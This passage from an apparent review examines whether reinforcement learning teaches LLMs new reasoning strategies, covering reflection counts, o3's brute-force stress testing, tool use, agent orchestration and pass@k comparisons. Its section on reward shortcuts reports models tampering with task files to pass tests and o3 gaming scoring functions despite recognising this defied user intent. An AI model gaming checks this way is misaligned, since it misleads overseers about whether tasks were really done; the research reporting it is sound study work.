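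The priming traces demonstrated the strategy to Llama, so primed Llama is not an example of a model acquiring an undemonstrated one. The experiment shows how much a demonstration can affect what reward achieves later. In Countdown, abandoning a bad combination leads directly to more solved puzzles. By contrast, the erased "Wait," was so incidental to the solutions Kou and colleagues used that they could replace it with "Next," or delete it, and the reward gave no incentive to preserve it.

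### Behaviour counts across ten base models

Most early attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result used Qwen models, which showed these behaviours from the start. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, therefore applied zero-RL to ten base models from several families, training each on about 8,000 mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. They had GPT-4o label the responses using the scheme from Gandhi and colleagues, but with enumeration (working through all the cases) in place of backward chaining.

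Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B changed little during training. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost none of the responses to about half. The trained model would substitute a solution back into the original expression and, when it failed, try another. Verification and enumeration increased three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. No behaviour became more common in Mistral-7B-v0.1, and its longer responses were gibberish in a mixture of languages.

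Zeng and colleagues describe reflection in Mistral-Small-24B as emerging from scratch. But training used 8,192 rollouts per step, so even a behaviour present in one response in a thousand would have appeared about eight times per step. Reflection may also have looked rarer than it was, because base models often drift off the question before producing a solution to check.

Kou and colleagues studied the same trained Mistral model and found only 7 matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. Several of these were inside garbled text, and the genuine ones all came after the final answer. If GPT-4o's labels are roughly right, the model learned to check its work while almost never using the word. Zeng and colleagues had similarly found that the frequency of their reflective keywords stayed flat while DeepSeek-Math-7B was trained, even though the judged behaviours became more common. These results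 are a reason to distrust keyword counts, whether high or low, including those DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero.

Zeng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on short, high-quality solutions before reinforcement learning can limit how well a model eventually reasons. When they trained Mistral-Small-24B this way, its accuracy rose at first, but it ended up less accurate than the version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and it verified its work and enumerated cases less often. Longer fine-tuning made the effect worse.

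The results from Zeng and colleagues qualify the conclusion that Gandhi and colleagues drew from Llama. Llama-3.1-8B started with a low rate of verification, but the rate rose without priming. However, this was a larger model on a different task, and Zeng and colleagues had deliberately given it easy problems. Matching the difficulty of the problems to the model may have some of the same effect that priming had in Countdown.

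Later research also changed the explanation of why reflective examples help. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reflection in trained models mostly confirms the answer they already have. Training on reflective traces still makes the first attempt more accurate, so some of the benefit may be that the model has less need to reflect.

### Automated judges of reflection

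Counts of a behaviour depend on a language model to identify it, and the model's errors can even reverse the apparent direction of a trend. Kou and colleagues tested this on 60 sentences, some from the Olmo 3 base model and some from late in its RL-Zero training. Ten annotators with PhD-level training, working blind, agreed on whether each sentence revised an earlier step. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate how common revisions were overall.

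| Labeller | Sentences that revise, base model | Sentences that revise, late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became about twelve times as common according to the human panel, but half as common according to Qwen2.5-7B, the study's main judge. The judge agreed with the panel moderately well sentence by sentence (κ = 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but revisions were so rare in the base model's text that the judge's false positives outnumbered the real cases. The human estimate is also rough, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0% for the later checkpoint.

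Stronger judges may be more reliable. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), GPT-4o's labels for six reasoning behaviours matched a manual check of 120 traces on 95.1% of 720 decisions. Agreement between GPT-4o and three other judges was lower, with κ between 0.46 and 0.56, and they disagreed most about the vaguer behaviours. Since *SimpleRL-Zoo* also used GPT-4o as its judge, the large rise it reported for Mistral-Small-24B is probably real. The size of the rise is less certain, partly because Zeng and colleagues counted every response that contained a behaviour at least once, and longer responses are more likely to contain one. When a judged change is small or starts from a very low rate, researchers need human labels for a sample from both the start and end of training to tell whether the behaviour rose or fell.

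## Brute-force checks, tool use and reward shortcuts in code training

Training on code is a good place to look for new strategies because real checks are easier to identify there. A program that runs two solutions and compares their outputs is much clearer evidence of a check than a word such as "wait". In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that its reasoning model o3 had learned to test fast programs against slow, simple ones. According to the company, o3 no longer needed the selection procedure that its staff had designed for an earlier model. Training on code can also teach a model to earn the reward without doing the task, which no developer would set out to demonstrate.

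### The selection procedure for o1-ioi

OpenAI compared the two models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 600 points in total, and each problem is split into subtasks with their own points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

The earlier model, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming problems. It competed in the live contest using the hand-designed procedure. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote generators of random test inputs and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the problem's rules. The procedure kept the inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, ran the candidates on 256 of them, and grouped the programs whose outputs matched every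 time. Grouping helps because correct programs usually produce the same outputs, whereas wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

The procedure then ranked the candidates using a learned scoring function and their results on the model's own tests and the contest's public tests. It submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

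| Model | Submissions per problem | How the submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 of 1,024 attempts that used the most computation | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points without any selection, so it could already write programs good enough for gold. The difficulty was finding them among thousands of wrong ones, and the hand-designed selection procedure recovered only part of the difference in score. A model that recognised its own mistakes could have scored much higher.

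OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems after the contest, without splitting them into subtasks or grouping the programs by output. The contest took place after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI also searched for leaked problems and found none.

### How a brute-force check works

A contest program has to be correct and fast, and the sample tests that come with a problem rarely cover every case. According to OpenAI, when a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the outputs of the two.

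Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list, where a run must contain at least one number. A brute-force program adds up every possible run and keeps the largest total. This is easy to get right, but a list of 100,000 numbers contains about 5 billion runs, so the program would take too long. A faster program goes through the list once, keeping a running total and resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the programmer also sets the best sum so far to zero at the start, the program returns 0 for the list −3, −1, when the right answer is −1.

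The check generates small random lists, runs both programs on each one and reports any disagreement. Small lists keep the slow program quick and reveal this bug sooner. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, a quarter of all two-number lists are entirely negative, while a list of 100 numbers almost never is. But the check can miss a misreading of the problem if both programs give the same wrong answer, and small inputs cannot reveal that the fast program is still too slow for large ones.

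Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ALGO*, measured how much easier the slow program is to write. They asked ChatGPT for a straightforward solution to each problem and separately for an efficient one, and counted correct programs regardless of speed. On contest problems, 72.0% of the straightforward solutions were correct, compared with 7.9% of the efficient ones. On the simpler problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, the rates were almost the same, at 70.1% and 72.5%. A model can therefore use brute force as a fairly reliable reference on the contest problems, where its fast programs usually fail.

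An outcome reward can teach this check without rewarding it directly. When the model finds a disagreement, it can fix the fast program before submitting, so these rollouts should earn the reward more often than ones where it submits its first draft.

### How much the check contributed to o3's score

OpenAI published one example of o3 running such a check. The model tested its program on random strings of one to four letters, in at most 30 comparisons, and found no mismatch. The example shows that o3 could carry out the whole check, but not that the check caught an error. OpenAI says o3 does this often but gives no rate, and it reports no experiment that prevented o3 from running the check. We therefore don't know how many of the 395.64 points depended on it. o3 also had much more training than o1, so it may have written better programs even before checking them.

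OpenAI did some of the selection, choosing o3's 50 submissions from 1,024 attempts by taking those that had used the most computation. This may work because longer attempts contain more testing, but the paper doesn't examine this.

On Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full procedure. OpenAI ranked o3's attempts with a learned scoring function, and the results for individual problems suggest that this ranking mattered. On one problem, only 6 of 1,162 attempts were correct, so ten random submissions would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the first ranked submission was correct. On another problem with 7 correct attempts, however, none of the ten ranked submissions was correct.

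OpenAI says that o3's check only partly reproduces the o1-ioi procedure. Both compare programs on random inputs, but the o1-ioi procedure compared thousands of candidates with one another, whereas o3 compared its program with a reference it had written for the purpose. The claim that o3 replaced human engineering is fair for the grouping and most of the ranking rules, but not for generating many attempts and choosing among them, which still happened outside the model.

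### Whether o3 had seen the check before

Programmers call this routine stress testing, and they were using it long before o3. In April 2020, the contestant leafvillageninja asked on Codeforces for a faster way to do it. The post, *How should I do stress testing of my solution during a contest?*, lists the steps as writing a brute-force solution, generating random tests, running both programs and comparing their outputs. Singh, Bhowmick and colleagues, in *No Stress No Gain*, describe stress testing as a technique that expert programmers commonly use.

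Researchers had also built the routine into software for language models. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had one model write the brute-force reference and a generator of random inputs, and used them to test programs from other models. The references were correct on 88.5% of their LeetCode problems. Using them to choose among programs that Codex had already written raised the share of contest problems solved with a single submission eightfold. Singh and colleagues later did something similar with the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. At best, this solved 246 of 307 olympiad problems, 17 more than a majority vote over the models' answers. Because the external check still helped, these two models were evidently not getting its full benefit on their own.

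The o3 case can therefore meet only some of the four meanings of "undemonstrated". People already knew the strategy, and a base model trained on public programming discussions had almost certainly encountered descriptions of it. We don't know whether the base model ever used it, because OpenAI published no sorted samples from that model. The weakest meaning requires only that no worked example between pretraining and reinforcement learning showed o3 the strategy. OpenAI implies this when it says that the strategy emerged from reinforcement learning, but it has not released the training data or said whether o3 learned from any of the test generators and validators that o1-ioi wrote under instruction. The case meets this meaning if we accept OpenAI's account, but nobody has shown that it meets a stronger one.

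### Learning when to run code

A brute-force check is of little use to a model that can't run programs. OpenAI says it trained o1 to write and run code, but gives few details. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar training more fully, so readers can compare the strategies it calls emergent with the examples the model had already imitated.

The ByteDance researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained for conversation. They took written solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model replace calculations with short programs and their results. After discarding examples with the wrong final answer, they fine-tuned Qwen on the rest. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on whether the model had used code or whether the code had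 run. During each attempt, the model could write a program, receive the output or an error message, and continue.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| After imitating examples with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |

Feng and colleagues present the model's tool use as its own discovery, although they also say that the fine-tuning examples explicitly demonstrated when and how to run code. Reinforcement learning changed how the model used code. By the end, about 98% of its responses contained code, the programs were nearly five times as long, and the first ones appeared earlier in the response. The examples had shown code replacing individual calculations, but in one published response the trained model used it to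 search through the possible four-digit answers. This looks like a substantial extension of a demonstrated strategy, although one response isn't enough to establish how common such searches were or whether the fine-tuning data contained any.

The claim about self-correction is stronger. In one response, the model's program failed because it called a function that it had not defined in the same block of code. After seeing the error message, the model wrote "Oops", explained the problem and produced a version that ran. Feng and colleagues say that no training data explicitly taught the model to repair code. The instructions for preparing the fine-tuning data partly support this. They required the inserted programs to be executable, so examples of a program crashing and the model repairing it were probably rare.

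But the same instructions said to preserve unsuccessful attempts in the original reasoning. So the model had already imitated solutions in which one approach fails and the writer tries another, and it only needed to respond to an error message in the same way. Its pretraining had presumably included many discussions of broken code too. The fine-tuning data therefore demonstrated the general pattern of the strategy, though it may not have included this specific form.

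The frequency of self-correction doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. It peaked early in training and then fell, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model writing fewer faulty programs. That is plausible, but they identified corrections by searching for words such as "oops" and "wait" after a program failed, so they would miss repairs made without such words. A better measure would be the share of failed programs that the model then fixes, before and after reinforcement learning.

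### Dividing work among agents

Some newer systems use several copies of a model, called agents, which can work on different parts of a task. How they divide the work is also a strategy, which developers can prescribe or leave to training. The Kimi Team (2026) left it to training in *Kimi K2.5*. During reinforcement learning, a lead agent could create sub-agents and assign them tasks, but the prompts didn't tell it to. The developers updated only the lead agent, because if the sub-agents changed too, it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or from bad work on one part of it.

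Left to the reward for results, the lead agent could settle into doing everything itself, a problem the developers call serial collapse. They therefore added two temporary rewards:

total reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (reward for sub-agents finishing their tasks) + reward for the result

The reward includes a term for finished tasks because an agent could otherwise earn the reward for creating sub-agents by starting many without a sensible plan. The developers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the result.

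They also limited the number of steps in a way that favoured working in parallel, by counting only the slowest sub-agent's steps when several ran at once. If the lead agent spends one step assigning tasks to three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the group uses 21 steps. One agent doing the same work would use at least 42. On searches that covered many sources, the trained system found and reported items more accurately than a single agent (an F1 score of 79.0% against 72.8%) and was up to 4.5 times as fast.

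The lead agent had to learn which tasks to split and how, so it may well have learned to make those decisions without being shown how. But the developers deliberately encouraged the use of sub-agents by rewarding it at first and choosing tasks that were difficult to finish without it.

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a system with no lead agent. Three small models played Minecraft together, trying to make an iron pickaxe. The researchers fine-tuned each on demonstrations of a single role: gathering wood, mining or crafting. At every turn, the agents submitted bids and the highest bidder acted.

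The agents learned these roles from demonstrations, but they learned the order in which to act through reinforcement learning. At the 120th decision of a game, the wood gatherer's share of turns fell from about 80% before this training to 45% afterwards, while the miner's rose from about 10% to 40%. Part of the shift could reflect better play, since a team that collects its wood sooner will need to mine sooner. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the agents' trained playing skills fixed and changed only the bidding. The average reward was 27.2 with the original bidding and 41.5 with the trained bidding, so the agents had learned something about who should act when. These averages are rough, with standard errors of about 5 points each.

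Xu and colleagues also used a more informative training signal than an outcome reward. They replayed games from the same point with a different agent acting, then trained the original agent to prefer whichever bid had led to the better result. This showed directly whether another agent should have taken the turn, which a single reward at the end of a game does not show.

### Why an outcome reward can teach shortcuts

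A model that passes the checker's tests without doing the task gets the same reward as for an honest solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. The Kimi Team feared a mild form of it, in which a model starts sub-agents with nothing useful to do.

GRPO reinforces a shortcut more strongly on hard problems. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts solve a problem honestly and one more passes by using a shortcut. All nine get an advantage of about +0.88. If the problem is so hard that every honest attempt fails, the shortcut is the only success and gets +3.87. A problem in GRPO's dead zone, from which the model would otherwise learn nothing, can therefore start to produce a training signal that rewards only the shortcut.

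In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models discover shortcuts by themselves or learn them from examples. They turned the Countdown number game into a small programming task that a model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the task files. Training rewarded responses for passing the test and gave a small additional reward for correct formatting. The researchers also checked the arithmetic but did not use the result in training. A response that passed with wrong arithmetic must have used a shortcut.

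They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight publicly available models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to take shortcuts, while the other six got better at solving the puzzles instead. The opportunity to cheat was therefore not enough to make most of the models learn to do so, at least in a run of this length.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the solutions contained shortcuts. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first. Several started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 85% to 96%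 of its responses, depending on the sampling settings. Llama3.1-8B still did not learn the shortcut.

The concentration of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, 5% of which contained shortcuts, the rate eventually reached about 80%, even though the set had only 100 bad examples, around half as many as the original set.

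Demonstrations may also influence which shortcut a model adopts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, relied almost entirely on one kind of shortcut, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, always used another. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is weak evidence at best. A better test would train the same model on different demonstrations.

### How often models take shortcuts

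METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested o3 before its release and reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how often the model took shortcuts. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that the difference between the two sets of tasks could be due to their difficulty, the software around the model, or o3's ability to read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

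Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this behaviour. After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and the answer was "no" every time. Explicit instructions had little effect. On one task, o3 planned a shortcut in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. That increase amounts to only three runs, so the instruction may not have made shortcuts more likely.

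*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects figures showing that later models also take shortcuts. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor used another model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark, and that model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

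These percentages don't form a trend, because the tasks differ and METR counted attempts while Cursor counted successes. Rogero also finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. In Cursor's data they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models, but on a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking.

These tests cannot directly show where a shortcut came from. METR points out that a model receives no reward during an evaluation, so the claim that it learned to cheat in training is an inference. Evidence from training strengthens that inference. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over people's instructions as training progressed. Shortcuts can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites an image classifier that learned from labelled chest scans to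 recognise which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

Developers can demonstrate a shortcut without knowing it, even though they have every reason to leave shortcuts out of the worked examples. The o4-mini data show how this can happen, because a filter that keeps every passing solution also keeps those that use a shortcut. The two models that learned shortcuts from reinforcement learning alone are better evidence that models can learn them without being shown, since Khalifa and colleagues gave these models no examples. Even so, both models had earlier training for conversation or code, and their pretraining text had surely mentioned people gaming tests. To establish that reward alone taught a shortcut, researchers would have to inspect that earlier data using a measure of success that the shortcut can't satisfy.

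## Testing whether the base model could already solve the problem

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model fails on, researchers can give the base model more attempts. If it succeeds on the fiftieth attempt, training made the solution more frequent but did not create it. If it still fails after thousands of attempts, training may have added something the base model lacked. Researchers have run this comparison on mathematics, code, puzzles and search tasks but still disagree about what the results mean. Their papers often call reasoning training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

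### The argument that training only reweights

Reasoning training can reward only solutions that appear in the model's own rollouts. By this argument, training changes how often a model uses solutions it already has but cannot give it new ones.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work out an idealised version. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *c*, and training can adjust the probabilities of all possible responses at once, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best adjustment multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor, e^β, and rescales the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. The new chance of success is

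e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If *c* is 1 in 10,000 and e^β is 10,000, the chance of success rises to about one half. The mix of correct responses stays the same, so a clever method that accounted for 1% of the successes before training still accounts for 1% afterwards. If *c* is exactly 0, it stays at 0 however weak the penalty.

Wu and colleagues give the usual reply that *c* is almost never exactly 0. A language model gives every possible next token some positive probability, so it can produce any finite text unless the sampling settings rule it out. The practical question is how rare a strategy can be before training misses it.

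### How rare is too rare

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If a strategy has a fixed chance of appearing in each one, the expected number of appearances is that chance multiplied by 5.3 million.

| Chance per rollout | Expected appearances | If the strategy suits only 1% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 530 | about 5 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 5 | 0.05 |
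| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

If the base model uses the strategy in 1 in 10,000 rollouts, the strategy should appear hundreds of times during training, but at 1 in 100 million it has about a 5% chance of appearing at all. GRPO can reinforce it only when a rollout that uses it reaches a correct answer and others in the same group fail.

The assumption of a fixed chance is the weakest part of this argument, because training changes the model. Suppose a strategy needs three steps, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a rollout. All three appear together in one rollout in a million. But if each step is useful by itself and training raises its chance to 1 in 10, the full strategy appears in one rollout in a thousand. The model can therefore come to use a strategy that was initially too rare to be likely to appear. But updates from other problems can instead make the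 model less likely to try the strategy.

Testing a base model is much less sensitive to rare strategies than training it is. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. A strategy used at that rate throughout R1-Zero's training run would have appeared almost 2,000 times. A finding that the base model never solved a problem therefore means only that it didn't solve it in the number of attempts researchers made.

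### Where the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the current dispute. It compared trained models with their starting models on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, over a wide range of *k*. Most of the mathematics models were zero-RL versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, taken from SimpleRL-Zoo. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. The largest *k* was 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues also tested two stronger mathematics models and several models trained on code or on problems with images.

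The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

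The curves can cross because the average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 60% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 5% to 48%. With 32 attempts, the base model solves 81% of the problems and the trained model 80%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly all of them.

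Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and found that its pass@256 fell further below the base model's as training continued. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy on a held-out set of olympiad problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, however, the trained model's pass@256 at step 150 was 97.2%, one point above the base model's.

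The researchers drew a stronger conclusion, that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model. They based this partly on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token) over the text)

For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. But perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide a rare step. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though it makes the whole response extremely unlikely. Perplexity would therefore barely change if the new idea were one unusual choice followed by routine algebra.

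In the same study, imitation expanded the set of problems a model could solve, although reinforcement learning did not. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every *k*. Wu and colleagues later compared the two methods more fairly by applying both to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than imitation with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% to 66.9%). So the base model was large enough to learn to solve more of these problems than it did with reinforcement learning.

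### Whether longer training helps

The developers of ProRL, an extended form of GRPO published in 2025, disputed the pessimistic reading. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argued that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. They also argued that the crossing appears mainly in areas such as mathematics, where the base model is already well trained.

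ProRL keeps the model exploring during a long training run by skipping problems on which every rollout gets the same reward, loosening the cap on some updates, and periodically replacing the reference model. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Comparisons with that starting model can show what the later training added, but not whether the model had been shown a strategy earlier.

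Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight authors, gave the trained and starting versions of the model the same number of attempts on each question, 8,192 in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects. They then sorted the questions by which version solved them.

| Version | Both solve | Only ProRL solves | Only the starting model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
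| ProRL v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Some of this movement is noise. A question that a model solves once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in a test of that size, so two tests of the same unchanged model would give different results for it almost half the time. Such noise should add about equally to gains and losses. It could explain some of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, but not why version 2 lost many more, 175.

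The results on puzzles are more favourable to ProRL. These puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated tasks that was also part of ProRL's training data.

| Puzzle | One attempt: starting model, ProRL | Largest number of attempts: starting model, ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph, hard version | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048) |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0%, 88% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
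| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2%, 10% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Family relationships | 14%, 84% | 100%, 88% (1,024) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |

On the 20-vertex graphs, the starting model's score rose from 41% with 1,024 attempts to 90% with 4,096, so more sampling would probably have closed the gap. Boxnet is better evidence of expansion because ProRL's lead grew from 7 points with one attempt to 15 points with 16,384. Wu and colleagues suggest that training might help a model combine steps that it could already perform unreliably, or write its answer in the form the checker expects. Neither explanation requires a wholly new skill, but the first would still produce a procedure that the starting model almost never completed.

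Most standard benchmarks leave little room to detect such gains because small models can solve nearly all of their problems with enough attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) selects 181 competition problems that at least one of a range of openly available base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. All of the models failed on 41 of them. ProRL's model and two other trained models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Skywork-OR1, did not substantially expand the set of problems that could be solved. But the benchmark covers only mathematics, the area where ProRL's developers expected the smallest gains.

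*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports more expansion, with ordinary reasoning training making some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, including problems from a held-out benchmark. As training continued, the model stopped being able to solve other problems, which increasingly cancelled the gain. Selecting problems because the base model failed them can also make training look more effective than it was. A model with a 0.3% success rate fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time, and a second test of the same length would find at least one success more than half the time even without training. The cleanest comparison would retest the base model on the same problems and subtract the number it solves from the number the trained model solves.

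### Why training loses rare solutions

In the idealised reweighting that Wu and colleagues describe, every correct response gains probability, so pass@k cannot fall for any *k*. But real training makes some problems harder to solve with many attempts, even as the model's single-attempt accuracy rises. Zhou (2026) calls this combination pass@k inversion in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* and attributes it to the small number of rollouts per problem.

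If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 92.3% of the time. At 0.2%, the figure is 98.4%. Such a group provides no learning signal in GRPO, but updates from easier problems change the same network and make its outputs less varied. The rare correct solution can become less likely before the model has sampled it often enough for reward to reinforce it.

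If this account is right, the damage should be concentrated on problems that the base model solves only rarely. Zhou defines these as problems with a success rate below 10% but more than a 40% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, which puts the lower limit on the success rate at about 0.2%. GRPO reduced pass@256 on these problems by an average of 39 points over three runs, but the net change across a whole test set was small, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

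To test the explanation, Zhou changed how training treated risky problems. Before training on a problem, the procedure sampled eight attempts from the base model. If all eight failed, it replaced the usual update with a penalty for drifting from the base model. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, and single-attempt accuracy rose from 25.1% with ordinary GRPO to 29.0%. This supports the idea that training had been erasing useful rare solutions. In a single run, leaving the risky problems out of training gave a Pass@256 of 70.5%, so part of the benefit may come from not training on them.

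The evidence is weaker than three runs might suggest. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run are identical to those from Yue and colleagues, so this comparison does not independently replicate the crossing. The paper also gives an average of 654 lost problems in the risky group but only 201 overall, without explaining how the two counts relate. The mechanism follows from the arithmetic of small groups, but the share of losses it causes is uncertain.

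### Attempts to reach further

If hard problems yield no successes to reward, one remedy is to give the model solutions to imitate. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds for five models. At the start of each round, they sampled the current model up to 256 times on each training problem to find problems at the edge of its ability or just beyond it. A teacher model wrote solutions for 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model being trained imitated them. Reinforcement learning then continued on problems chosen to be hard but still solvable for the model.

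Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reasoning training lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. A few dozen examples per round were apparently enough to produce these gains.

However, the gain came partly from showing the student examples. The teacher was told to check its work about halfway through, briefly look at another method and check for consistency at the end. The student therefore saw examples of the same habits that researchers in other studies hope will emerge from reward. Cai and colleagues compared the full training method only with the starting models and ordinary training, so we can't tell how much the examples, the choice of problems and the reward each contributed.

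Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 31% for a DeepSeek-trained model less than a fifth of its size. The larger model may have reached its output limit before finishing or written answers that the checker could not parse. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish within the limit or to format answers correctly.

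Mathematics may also be the wrong domain for this test. An agent that uses tools can act on what it finds, and repeated independent attempts cannot replace that ability. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first look up the director's name and then search for that person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use the tool at most *T* times.

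One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool and an outcome reward, then tested it on 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence. With one attempt per question, the trained agent solved 33.5% and the starting model solved 36.3%. With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the starting model solved 77. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, solved 73. The trained agent improved relative to the starting model as the number of attempts increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

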